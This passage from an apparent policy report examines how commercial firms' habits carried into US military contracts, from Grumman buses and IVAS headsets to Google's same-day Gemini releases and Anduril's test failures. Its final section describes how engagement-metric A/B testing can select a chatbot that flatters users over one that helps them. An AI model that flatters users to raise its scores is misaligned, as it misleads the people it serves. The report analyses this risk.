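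Boeing was responsible for the vehicle's overall design. *The U.S. Standard Light Rail Vehicle* (Cord, 1977) credits it to Boeing Vertol and discusses problems that came up during testing. But the job would have been hard for any company. No American company had built a streetcar of the previous standard type since 1951. According to *History in Motion*, an account by San Francisco's transit agency, SFMTA, the city had few manufacturers to choose from and needed an unusual vehicle that could serve both low stops on the street and high platforms in a new subway.

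The same Boeing division also built cars for Chicago's elevated and subway lines in the 1970s, according to Assembly, a manufacturing magazine. They were more conventional than the streetcars, and Chicago ran them into the 2010s. If aerospace habits had been the main problem with the streetcars, the Chicago cars should have had trouble too. The streetcars' unusual specification and the lack of recent experience look like better explanations.

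Grumman's bus was a more notorious failure and an even weaker example of persistence. Grumman made fighter planes for the Navy. In January 1978 it bought Flxible, a bus company, from Rohr, which made aircraft parts. Within months it was producing the 870, a new model that Rohr Flxible had begun developing in the mid-1970s. Time reported that more than 30 cities had ordered a total of 4,250 buses. Atlanta, the first buyer, had problems ranging from the air conditioning to the engine mounts.

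In December 1980 New York took all 637 of its new Grumman buses off the road after about four months of service. About 150 had cracks in the undercarriage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *N.Y., L.A. sideline new buses to inspect cracks*, and the transit authority withheld the $46 million it still owed the company. Curbside Classic's *Bus Stop Classic Grumman 870/Flxible Metro*, an enthusiast's history, reports that an engine and transmission had fallen out of a bus in passenger service earlier that month.

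Transit authorities outside New York had similar problems with the buses, so the city's potholes and maintenance were probably not the only causes. In 1981 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, contacted five transit authorities that had bought the buses. All five reported serious problems, chiefly cracked undercarriages. GAO's *New York City Transit Authority's Withdrawal of Its Grumman Flxible Buses* (1984) also reports that New York generally met or exceeded the manufacturer's suggested inspection schedule, though it did not always keep to its own stricter one. The city withdrew the buses permanently in 1984.

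Grumman's military habits can't explain the design of the bus's undercarriage, because another company had designed it before Grumman bought the design. Commercial Motor's *Hope for Flxible under General Automotive* reported in 1983 that Grumman was suing Rohr for $500 million, alleging that Rohr had misrepresented the bus and failed to disclose important facts. A federal appeals court sided with Rohr the following year, largely because Grumman had ample opportunity to inspect what it was buying.

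Rohr was an aerospace company too, and Curbside Classic lists saving weight among the goals of the design. Rohr's background in aircraft parts may well explain that goal, but many vehicle makers also tried to save weight after the 1973 oil crisis. Flxible had been building buses since 1924, so its engineers had many habits suited to the work. Later owners sold an improved version of the design until 1995.

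Rohr's trains should also be judged carefully. Rohr built the first cars for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system. In October 1972, one of its trains ran off the end of the line at Fremont when the automatic speed control failed, but Westinghouse had supplied the control equipment.

### A missile contract shapes a chip company

A military project influenced Fairchild Semiconductor when the firm had hardly any routines. Eight scientists and engineers founded the company in California in 1957. Early the next year it took its first order, for 500 transistors at $150 each, according to the Computer History Museum (2017). The part of IBM that worked for the government bought them for the B-70 bomber's computer. Other manufacturers had failed to meet IBM's specifications. Within five months Fairchild had designed the transistor, developed a process for making it, built a production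 line and delivered the order.

Autonetics, a division of North American Aviation, then chose a Fairchild transistor for the guidance computer of the Minuteman I, a nuclear missile that had to stand ready in its silo for long periods and work when needed. Reliability was a worry. The active part of Fairchild's early transistors was a small raised plateau of silicon, which relied on junctions, the boundaries between differently treated regions of the silicon, to control the current. These junctions were exposed at the plateau's sides, so a loose speck of metal inside the package could touch one and cause a short circuit.

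Jean Hoerni, one of the founders, solved this by making the transistor flat and leaving a protective layer of silicon dioxide over the junctions. The museum credits the Minuteman problem with stimulating this "planar process". Hoerni had sketched the basic idea in a notebook in December 1957, before the company had its first order, so the missile probably gave him a reason to develop an idea he already had.

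In *Making Silicon Valley* (2006), the historian Christophe Lécuyer describes how Fairchild tightened its testing and production control to meet Autonetics' demands for reliability. The firm carried that experience into its work for commercial customers in the 1960s. This looks like persistence from military to commercial work, and a young company's first large contracts are a plausible sensitive period.

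The planar process would have survived on its merits, so imprinting isn't needed to explain why it lasted. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* describes how the process turned transistor making from a handcraft into high-volume production that companies could automate. By the end of 1961, Fairchild was the largest American producer of high-performance silicon transistors. Competitors that had never worked on the Minuteman also adopted the process. Fairchild's testing and production controls are better candidates for an imprint, though commercial buyers also value reliable parts. Showing that these controls lasted out of habit would require evidence that Fairchild tested more than its commercial customers were willing to pay for.

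Some of the firm's know-how also predated it. *From tubes to chips*, the Issues in Science and Technology review of Lécuyer's book, highlights the links he documents between the region's vacuum tube makers, active since the 1920s, and its later chip companies. *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* credits much of the firm's culture to Noyce, the co-founder who ran it during its fastest growth, and to his hands-off management style.

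Fairchild depended heavily on military work in its early years, whereas the AI labs' 2025 defense contracts were small beside their consumer business. This may be the most important difference between them, and the Pentagon may therefore have much less power to teach the labs new routines than Autonetics had to teach Fairchild.

### The HoloLens as a soldier's headset

Microsoft's HoloLens, which the company sold mostly to businesses, was a headset that laid computer images over the wearer's view. In November 2018 the Army hired Microsoft to turn it into the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, which was to add night vision, maps, a radio link and a view through the soldier's rifle sight. The agreement was eventually worth up to about $22 billion over ten years.

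Microsoft and the Army developed IVAS much as a software company develops an app. In late 2019 soldiers tried out an ordinary HoloLens 2, not toughened for field use, according to Janes' *US Army IVAS problems fixed since DOT&E findings*. They then tried each later prototype and answered survey questions about it. The Army called this "Soldier Centered Design". The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) describes it as a significant shift from the traditional process, in which officials approve a list of requirements and hand it to a developer. Microsoft (2025) called it "our" approach and credited it with producing something "that soldiers love".

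The surveys after each trial did lead to changes, but the auditors found that the program had never set a minimum acceptance rating for going ahead. They warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use. The Army objected that this was the contract's ceiling, not its planned spending. It also argued that soldiers had been slow to accept night vision goggles, machine guns and the trucks that replaced horses, so early dislike proved little. That is a reasonable argument against letting a survey decide everything, but it does little to justify having no threshold.

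In May and June 2022, an infantry company field-tested version 1.0 of IVAS at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, while the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) observed. Soldiers carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with their existing equipment, then used both on live-fire ranges by day and night. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the company was more successful on its missions with the existing equipment. On the range where soldiers maneuvered in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly.

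Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, nausea, dizziness or neck strain. Many felt discomfort within three hours, according to C4ISRNET's *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022). They also complained that they could not tell friend from foe. But Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that soldiers and their leaders thought IVAS helped them navigate and coordinate their movements, and that the whole system was failing less often. Smaller but essential functions were still failing as often as before. The head of the test office recommended improvements and did not call the headset a failure.

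Several redesigns followed the trials. Janes reported that developers had already decided to narrow the field of view from 80 to 70 degrees while they dealt with damp and software crashes. Version 1.1 had a better low-light sensor. Version 1.2 had a new display unit and narrowed the field of view to 60 degrees. The Army bought about 5,000 units each of versions 1.0 and 1.1 while this work continued.

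In February 2025 Microsoft asked the Army to transfer the IVAS contract to Anduril, a defense technology company. The Army agreed in April, canceled the operational test of version 1.2 planned for that month and decided not to test, produce or field any version of IVAS, as DOT&E later reported. A successor program began under a new name, with prototype contracts for Anduril and a start-up called Rivet. The Army had been relying on Microsoft's HoloLens product line, and Microsoft confirmed in February 2025 that it was ending HoloLens hardware altogether, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Confirms End of HoloLens Mixed Reality Hardware* (2025).

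Almost all of the roughly 10,000 finished headsets will stay in storage, though soldiers did use some IVAS sets on patrol at the Mexican border in 2025. The program cost about $1.8 billion. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that version 1.2 was reliable enough but too expensive to produce in quantity (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*). GAO judged that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed the problems users reported with the earlier headsets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). The canceled test might have resolved this disagreement.

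The development process resembled Microsoft's commercial practice, and some of the problems came from the commercial technology. The Congressional Research Service notes that users of ordinary headsets report similar symptoms. But the Army helped choose the method. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, told Congress that the Army's fast-moving requirements had led the program to adopt "immature technologies", which then needed redesigning.

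GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) presents IVAS as evidence that the Pentagon is not commercial enough. In GAO's account, successful companies also build products through repeated trials, but they review the case for each product at least every six months and hold back most of the money until they have a design that works. In December 2020, the Pentagon authorized the purchase of up to 10,000 IVAS units on condition that the Army fix problems already found in testing. The Army then bought them although important problems remained. If rapid iteration did carry over from Microsoft, the willingness to stop, which is part of what makes iteration work in a commercial setting, seems not to have carried over with it.

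### Digital escorts in the Pentagon's cloud

Microsoft maintains its commercial cloud services with engineers around the world, including in China and India. When a customer reports a fault, Microsoft assigns whoever knows the system best. In July 2025 the nonprofit news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade.

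Pentagon rules require people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft dealt with this by hiring "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who worked between foreign engineers and the government's computers. An engineer in China would answer a request for help, meet an escort on a video call and send commands, which the escort copied into the Pentagon's system. The escorts often had too little technical knowledge to tell what the commands did. A current escort said "we really can't tell" whether the engineers' work was malicious. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, requiring a security clearance but listing technical skills only as desirable.

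Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, told ProPublica that Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He considered that far too expensive, and escorts became "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said the arrangement let Microsoft "go to market faster". Another former employee recalled objecting that it was too risky and being overruled. Microsoft said the escorts were trained and backed by other controls, such as activity logs and automated checks of code. ProPublica did not establish that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack.

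The Pentagon had asked for something different, but Microsoft kept its global support routine and added a step in front of it. Conflicts like this make it easier to see whether a routine persists. ProPublica later found a similar arrangement in a Microsoft cloud for other government customers, so the routine was not confined to one contract. However, cost could explain most of this without habit. Microsoft already had the engineers, replacing them would have been expensive, and its managers knowingly avoided that expense.

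Within days of the first report, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth condemned the practice, Microsoft announced that it would stop using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud. If it could really drop them that quickly, that is further evidence that the arrangement was closer to a policy than an imprint. Escorting itself did not end at once. ProPublica reported that new Pentagon rules in September barred staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified, and that a new law in December required the Pentagon to block direct or indirect access by people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

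The Pentagon's IT agency had approved the arrangement, perhaps without understanding it, by accepting a security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The plan, which ProPublica obtained, described "escorted access" for people who had not passed background screening, but did not mention that some of them were foreigners working abroad. Microsoft also chose and paid the outside firm that assessed its security, as the government's process allows.

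A wider investigation suggests this was not the only oversight. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, found that federal reviewers had approved another large Microsoft cloud product even though the company had not fully explained how it protected sensitive data. A supplier's old routine is more likely to survive when the customer doesn't check for it.

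### Common patterns and missing cases

Modification centers let Ford keep mass-producing a nearly fixed airplane design at Willow Run, and escorts let Microsoft keep its engineers where they were while they worked on the Pentagon's cloud. Both arrangements put a separate group between the company's old routine and the military's new requirement, so the main organization had to change little. The modification centers worked better because their workers could alter the airplanes, while many escorts could not judge the commands they were entering. If an AI lab adds a government team or a review step to its consumer business, it will similarly matter whether the people there have the skill and authority to change what reaches the military.

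The customer helped cause the outcome in each of these histories. The government kept changing the bomber, federal agencies supported ambitious specifications for transit vehicles, and Autonetics insisted on reliability. The Army bought headsets before they worked, and the Pentagon's reviewers accepted a vague security plan. The customers' influence makes it hard to isolate the effect of the companies' habits, though it doesn't excuse the companies.

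The selection of these cases is also a problem, because most of them are famous for something that went wrong. Auditors and investigative reporters look for waste and danger, and they rarely write about a contract on which a commercial firm adjusted and delivered without trouble. Boeing's rail cars for Boston and San Francisco became a standard example of aerospace overconfidence, while few people outside Chicago remember the ones it built for that city. The well-known successes are biased differently, because museums and company histories tend to celebrate inventions and leave out routine contracts.

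Even if a firm's background had no effect on whether its first contract in a new market failed, someone who collected only the failures would find an old habit in each, because every established firm has old habits. It is also easy to pick a habit that explains a failure after it happens. The Grumman buses cracked, so critics could blame an aircraft maker's obsession with saving weight. If the buses had been too heavy, critics could have blamed a military contractor's tendency to overbuild.

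The $1.8 billion IVAS headset is weak evidence that commercial habits are especially dangerous, because defense firms doing their usual work also fail often. The GAO report that criticizes IVAS also covers three programs led by long-established defense contractors. The Space Force canceled one of them, a GPS control system, in April 2026 after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The estimated cost of the Sentinel missile had risen by nearly $35 billion, and the F-35 fighter's original development program finished over a decade late.

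A fairer study would start with every company that won its first military contract in a given period, including both those whose products worked and those now forgotten. It would record each company's routines before the military work began and compare the results with those of established defense firms doing similar jobs. Nobody seems to have assembled such a sample.

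## Rapid iteration in military AI

Rapid iteration is the easiest of the three product habits to follow from outside, because companies publish dated announcements of their releases. In May 2026, a new Google model reached the Pentagon on the same day as the public. A year earlier, the Pentagon had cut most of the civilian posts in the office that oversees its operational tests. Neither fact shows that fast releases have made a military system less safe. Better evidence on that question comes from Anduril, a young arms company whose test failures and repairs the press has followed closely.

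### Two release cycles

Suppose a company makes a model that summarizes long documents, and sells it both to the public and to an army that wants summaries of patrol reports.

Before a public release, the company tests the model offline, using stored examples instead of real users. Staff might check its summaries of several thousand documents and try to provoke harmful answers. The company then offers the model to a small share of users, often as a "preview", and monitors ratings, complaints and error logs. If it finds nothing alarming, it releases the model to everyone and corrects later faults through updates. When an update goes badly wrong, engineers roll it back by sending users' requests to the previous version. This can take only minutes, because the model runs on computers the company controls.

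In the traditional military process, officials first write requirements, for example that no more than one summary in 1,000 may leave out a report of a buried bomb. In the hazard analysis, engineers ask what happens if a summary does leave one out, such as a patrol driving down that road, and what would catch the mistake. Developmental testers check the model against the requirement. Operational testers then give it to ordinary soldiers, who may be tired, hurried and on a bad connection. A senior official accepts the remaining risk and authorizes the system, and units receive it with training. After that, under change control, someone must decide what each change could affect and which tests to repeat before it reaches the units.

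| Question | Consumer release | Military release |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the model is for? | Each user | Officials who write the requirements |
| Who looks for the dangers of a particular use? | Mostly users, after release | Safety engineers, before release |
| Who first tries it on real work? | Preview users | Soldiers in an operational test |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | Users, by agreeing to the terms | A named senior official |
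| What happens when the model changes? | The company releases it and watches | Someone decides which tests to repeat |

The consumer cycle therefore leaves users to find out whether the model suits their purpose and what happens when it fails. This is tolerable when the harm is small and falls on the person who finds the fault. In the patrol example, an analyst reads the summary, but somebody else drives down the road. Rollback is also less useful to the army, since restoring the old model doesn't undo decisions people have already made with the new one.

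The military also has faster routes than this. GAO reviewed the Pentagon's test policies and found some support for iterative testing in the rules for software and urgent needs, but such practices were largely missing from the rules for major programs and for the "middle tier", a fast-track route for new weapons. GAO thought the Pentagon should test iteratively more often, involve testers early and get feedback from users throughout. So GAO does not object to iteration itself, provided that each round includes testing. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

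### When a test takes longer than a version lasts

Suppose the company replaces its model every six weeks and a full military test campaign takes twelve. Testers receive version 1 on the day of its release. Version 2 replaces it in week 6, and version 3 is released in week 12, when the testers finish their report on version 1. If a second team starts testing version 2 in week 6, it finishes in week 18, when version 4 is released. Hiring more teams would not solve the problem, because each report would still cover a model that had been replaced six weeks earlier.

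If each version stays in use for R weeks and testing takes T weeks from its release, the army has a tested version for R − T weeks out of every R. If T is at least R, the army never has one. With a new version every six weeks, cutting the test campaign from twelve weeks to four would give the army a tested version for two weeks in every six.

The army could instead hold each version back until its test report is ready. A single team could then test every second version, and soldiers would use each tested version for twelve weeks. Soldiers would always have a tested model, but it would be two or three releases behind the one available to the public.

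This only works if the old version remains available. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wanted to know whether the labs had given the Pentagon their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. He said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the government could do much more with the weights than with access alone. An Anthropic official told the outlet that the company does not share its weights. Without the weights, a customer depends on the vendor and its cloud partners to keep an old version running.

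A model's behavior can also change without any change to its weights, for example when a company edits the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that Grok's antisemitic output in July 2025 came from an updated system prompt. An army that tracked only the model's name and version number could miss such a change.

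### What carries over from one version to the next

Some test results remain valid when the model changes. If testers have established that only authorized people can log in, that the system records what they do, and that it can't send data outside the network, those results hold as long as the surrounding software stays the same. Tests on a fixed set of examples have to be repeated, but a computer can often run them overnight.

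A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still make errors the old one didn't. Suppose the old version correctly summarizes 920 of 1,000 test reports and the new one 940. The new version may have fixed 50 of the old version's 80 errors and introduced 30 others. Soldiers who had learned where the old version went wrong would not know about the 30 new errors.

Rare failures take far more testing to detect. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, that chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials. Testers who want to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000 therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They have to start again with each new version unless they can show that the update didn't change the relevant behavior, which is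 very hard to do for a large language model without rerunning the trials. If a computer can score the answers, 3,000 trials are easy to run, but if each trial needs a soldier, testers have to run 500 a week to finish within six weeks.

Results about how people work with the model carry over least well from one version to the next. Suppose soldiers caught nine in ten of version 1's bad summaries. Version 2 might make fewer but more plausible mistakes, and the soldiers might catch only half of them. To find out, the army would need another trial with soldiers, which is the slowest and most expensive kind.

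### From eight weeks to the same day

Google has gone furthest in closing the gap between consumer and military releases. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro model reached the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal in April 2026. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said this was "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Military users had already tried it in preview for several weeks. The Pentagon's announcement, reported on April 27 in Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026), also covered a smaller model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to both consumers and the Pentagon 22 days later, on May 19.

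Joshua Marcuse, Google Public Sector's director of defense strategy, called this unprecedented in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. He expects simultaneous release to become a basic requirement and advises agencies to add model upgrades every month. Marcuse has an obvious interest in government demand for Google's products, but nobody seems to dispute the date.

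Google's staff attribute the same-day release more to security approval than to model testing. Many government clouds use separate data centers, but Google runs government work on its commercial infrastructure and uses software to keep it apart from other customers' work. Dahut said that this lets the company get its commercial software accredited faster than competitors can. The accreditation covers security, not the accuracy of the model's answers. Jonathan Hudgins, a Google manager and Air Force reserve officer, said in *GenAI.mil*, an AFCEA article that Google sponsored, that the same-day release was possible only with this kind of cloud.

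Hudgins also said that every new military capability goes through "a rigorous test and evaluation process". Neither he nor Marcuse describes a military test of Gemini 3.5 Flash, though Google could have tested it thoroughly before release and the Pentagon could have had early access. The earlier eight-week delay had a probably unplanned benefit, because millions of consumers used Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Google could fix the faults they found. With a same-day release, military users encounter faults at the same time as everyone else.

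Google announced the next model in the series, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on July 21 (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*). A twelve-week test campaign that began on May 19 would have ended on August 11, three weeks after the announcement. The invented release dates above are therefore close to real ones.

How much this matters depends on what people use the model for. Hudgins described the uses he sees for AI agents on the portal as generally administrative and low-risk, with people still reviewing the results. A full operational test for software that drafts award citations would be a waste of money. But Khlaaf argues that small errors in administrative work can accumulate and end up in intelligence and operational decisions. In the same sponsored article as Hudgins, Marcuse imagined a use that isn't administrative, combining imagery, maps and intercepted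 signals to find a pilot floating in the ocean.

In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but Tucker reported that it took until the end of August. Unlike Google, OpenAI apparently did not already have an approved environment for new models.

The Gemini release is weak evidence that a habit from consumer products persisted, because the Pentagon also wanted new models quickly. Its January 2026 strategy memo called for new models within 30 days of their public release, and Marcuse credits the administration with trying to shorten the delay.

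### Fewer people to check

When the Pentagon signed up the four labs in July 2025, DefenseScoop asked how it had vetted their models. A defense official replied that the department would assess risks and opportunities during prototyping and was following "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". Shanahan thought the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to promise plainly that it would test the models with the companies. He was happy for people to experiment, but wanted the companies' own test results and independent government tests before anyone used the models in operations.

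Khlaaf was more critical. She said that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than these contracts had allowed, and that the published results for the four models would probably fall short of what the military normally expects of critical systems. She did not say how long testing should take, and accepted that some experimental contracts may not require it. She also saw the cuts to the Pentagon's test office as a sign that the Pentagon wanted faster adoption without the usual checks.

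Congress created that office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. He expected this to save $300 million a year and get systems to troops faster. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026.

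The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though the cuts do not account for the whole drop because some programs had ended or merged. The remaining staff told GAO that they now oversaw more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO agreed that the office was able to do less, but also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

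The office was already giving fast-track weapons little attention. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier programs, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). In 2026 the office also removed its public reports from its website, including old ones, because adversaries might use AI to compile American weaknesses from them. Two members of Congress objected that the law requires the annual reports to be online (Defense News, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

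DOT&E mostly oversees weapons programs, so its loss of testers probably did little to speed up the deployment of a chatbot on an unclassified portal. The loss matters more for weapons that contain AI, and for companies such as Anduril. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI seems more relevant to chatbots, and it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

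### Anduril and the value of failure

Anduril began in 2017 with the idea of developing weapons at its own expense and selling them finished, instead of waiting for the Pentagon to order a design. Arena Magazine names five founders: Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf, Joseph Chen and Matt Grimm. Luckey had created Oculus, which made virtual reality headsets for consumers, and Chen had worked there. The other three came from Palantir. Schimpf's testimony to Congress, *Statement of Brian Schimpf* (2023), contrasted Anduril's approach with an older model of contracting that he called "hardware first, software second".

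Anduril did not move from consumer to military customers, so its habits were never tested by such a change. If those habits came from Oculus and Palantir, the founders brought them, much as Acorn's engineers brought their design methods to ARM. Palantir was already an experienced government contractor, so it is hard to call those habits purely commercial.

Several failures of Anduril's systems became public in November 2025. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarizes the reports by Reuters and The Wall Street Journal. In May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped automatically during a Navy exercise because they had not followed their instructions. In August, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, Fury, before a planned test flight. The same month, an interceptor drone crashed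 in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. In November, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests.

Anduril wrote, "We do fail … a lot," in a post quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that failures are an essential part of progress. Schimpf, now chief executive, told Semafor that people in the industry were looking for ways to knock the company down.

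Anduril's reply is reasonable as an account of engineering, since a company that never fails in a test is probably testing too gently. Established suppliers fail as well. General Atomics, which makes a rival to Fury, lost an aircraft in April 2026 because of a fault in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Fury completed a live-fire test in July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Nobody outside Anduril can compare failure rates, because outsiders don't know how many of the thousands of tests were trivial, and reporters hear about only some of the failures.

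The reply that tests exist to produce failures does not address the most serious complaint about the boats, which was about how the test was run. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that there had been continuous safety violations and that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a hostile blog post, quotes these claims from The Wall Street Journal. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

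### The Army's command-and-control prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army system that combines data from soldiers, vehicles and sensors. Anduril won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms, and had it working in a field test eight weeks later. "So we're not waiting to create some sort of perfect system," an Anduril manager said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

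*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, describes a September 5 memo by Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype. Chiulli called the system "very high risk". According to the memo, any authorized user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

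Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing security problems, and that the Army said it had mitigated the risks.

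Later accounts support at least part of this. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), an Army official said that by summer 2026 every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joined the system. During one recent test, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators looked into it. The Army seems to have taken less than a year to fix a weakness that might have lasted much longer in a system with yearly updates.

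Soldiers also got changes that people writing requirements in an office probably would not have thought of. An early version of the tablet software made them type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors to fix this, and soldiers can now log in once while other security checks run in the background. Repeated trials are very good at finding such problems. But the Army and the companies could have specified from the start, without trials, that a system holding classified data should restrict access and keep a log.

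The consumer habit could do harm here. A start-up with a few hundred trial users can reasonably put off access controls until it knows whether anyone wants the product. Anduril and its partners may have put them off without thinking much about it, but the Army had asked for a working prototype in a hurry, and any contractor might have done the same. The companies' quick response after the memo suggests that the order of work was easy to change once the customer insisted.

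The Army's leaders remain committed to speed. In a U.S. Army article, an official argued that the greatest risk to national defense is "not moving fast enough". Even the auditors who want more testing share some of this impatience. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, called the Pentagon "alarmingly slow" to deliver new weapons, according to Defense Daily. Delays can also cause casualties if soldiers must fight with worse equipment in the meantime, and those casualties can't be counted in a test report.

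### Failing in a test and failing in the field

A test failure is useful only if people nearby are out of danger and nobody is relying on the system to work. Someone must also find the cause and repeat the test after the repair, and the buyer must be willing to wait for the result. A drone crash on an empty range can meet all of these conditions, but the 22-acre fire and the sailors' warning suggest that some of Anduril's tests put people nearby in danger.

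In the field, the enemy controls many of the conditions a drone must work in. Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone frustrated Ukrainian military personnel because it struggled when Russian forces jammed satellite navigation, according to the Reuters report that The Daily Upside summarizes. Engineers can also learn from failures like this, since wartime jamming is hard to reproduce on a test range, but the soldiers who needed the drone had to manage without it.

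Consumer software companies have little reason to separate testing from real use, because the first weeks of real use are their last stage of testing. A military preview can work the same way if people use it for their actual jobs. Having a backup then becomes important. At a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, some soldiers lost access to parts of NGC2 when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps beside their new tablets because they were still learning to use the tablets.

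Hardware also overheated at that exercise, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water. The division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, called the system "ready, but not done". Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, said that failures in the desert were good and that the Army would abandon anything that did not perform as advertised. If the Army does so, it will show a willingness to stop that it lacked in the IVAS headset program.

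Officials called the exercise a success on the day it ended and said the Army would soon deliver the core of NGC2 to other units, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). In June, the Army had chosen Anduril's software as the common data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. Two divisions had spent nearly a year finding out where the prototype failed. Officials and vendors do not expect the next units to need as long.

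## Measuring military AI by usage and speed

A company that releases new versions every few weeks needs a quick way to choose between them, and consumer software companies usually compare metrics. Most of the figures the Pentagon publishes about its AI measure how many people use a system or how fast it works. Figures on how often these systems are wrong are scarce, and most are old.

### How a number picks a product

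Suppose a company wants people to find its chatbot useful. Usefulness is hard to observe, so the product team picks something it can count, such as the share of users who come back the next day. The team then runs an A/B test, giving the current version to 50,000 randomly chosen users and a new version to another 50,000. If 20,000 people in the first group come back and 20,500 in the second, the difference is unlikely to be luck, because chance alone typically produces a gap of about 155 people between groups of this size. The company then releases the new version to everyone, and the next candidate has to outperform it in the same kind of test.

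This works well as long as people come back mainly because the chatbot helped them. But people may also come back to a chatbot that flatters them. Suppose the score that the team sees is the sum of two things it can't see separately:

| Version | Usefulness | Flattery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| B | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| C | 68 | 12 | 80 |

The team releases version C, which is the least useful of the three. Early on, when versions differ widely in usefulness, the most useful one usually scores best. As the team runs out of simple improvements, flattery may become the easiest way to raise the score.

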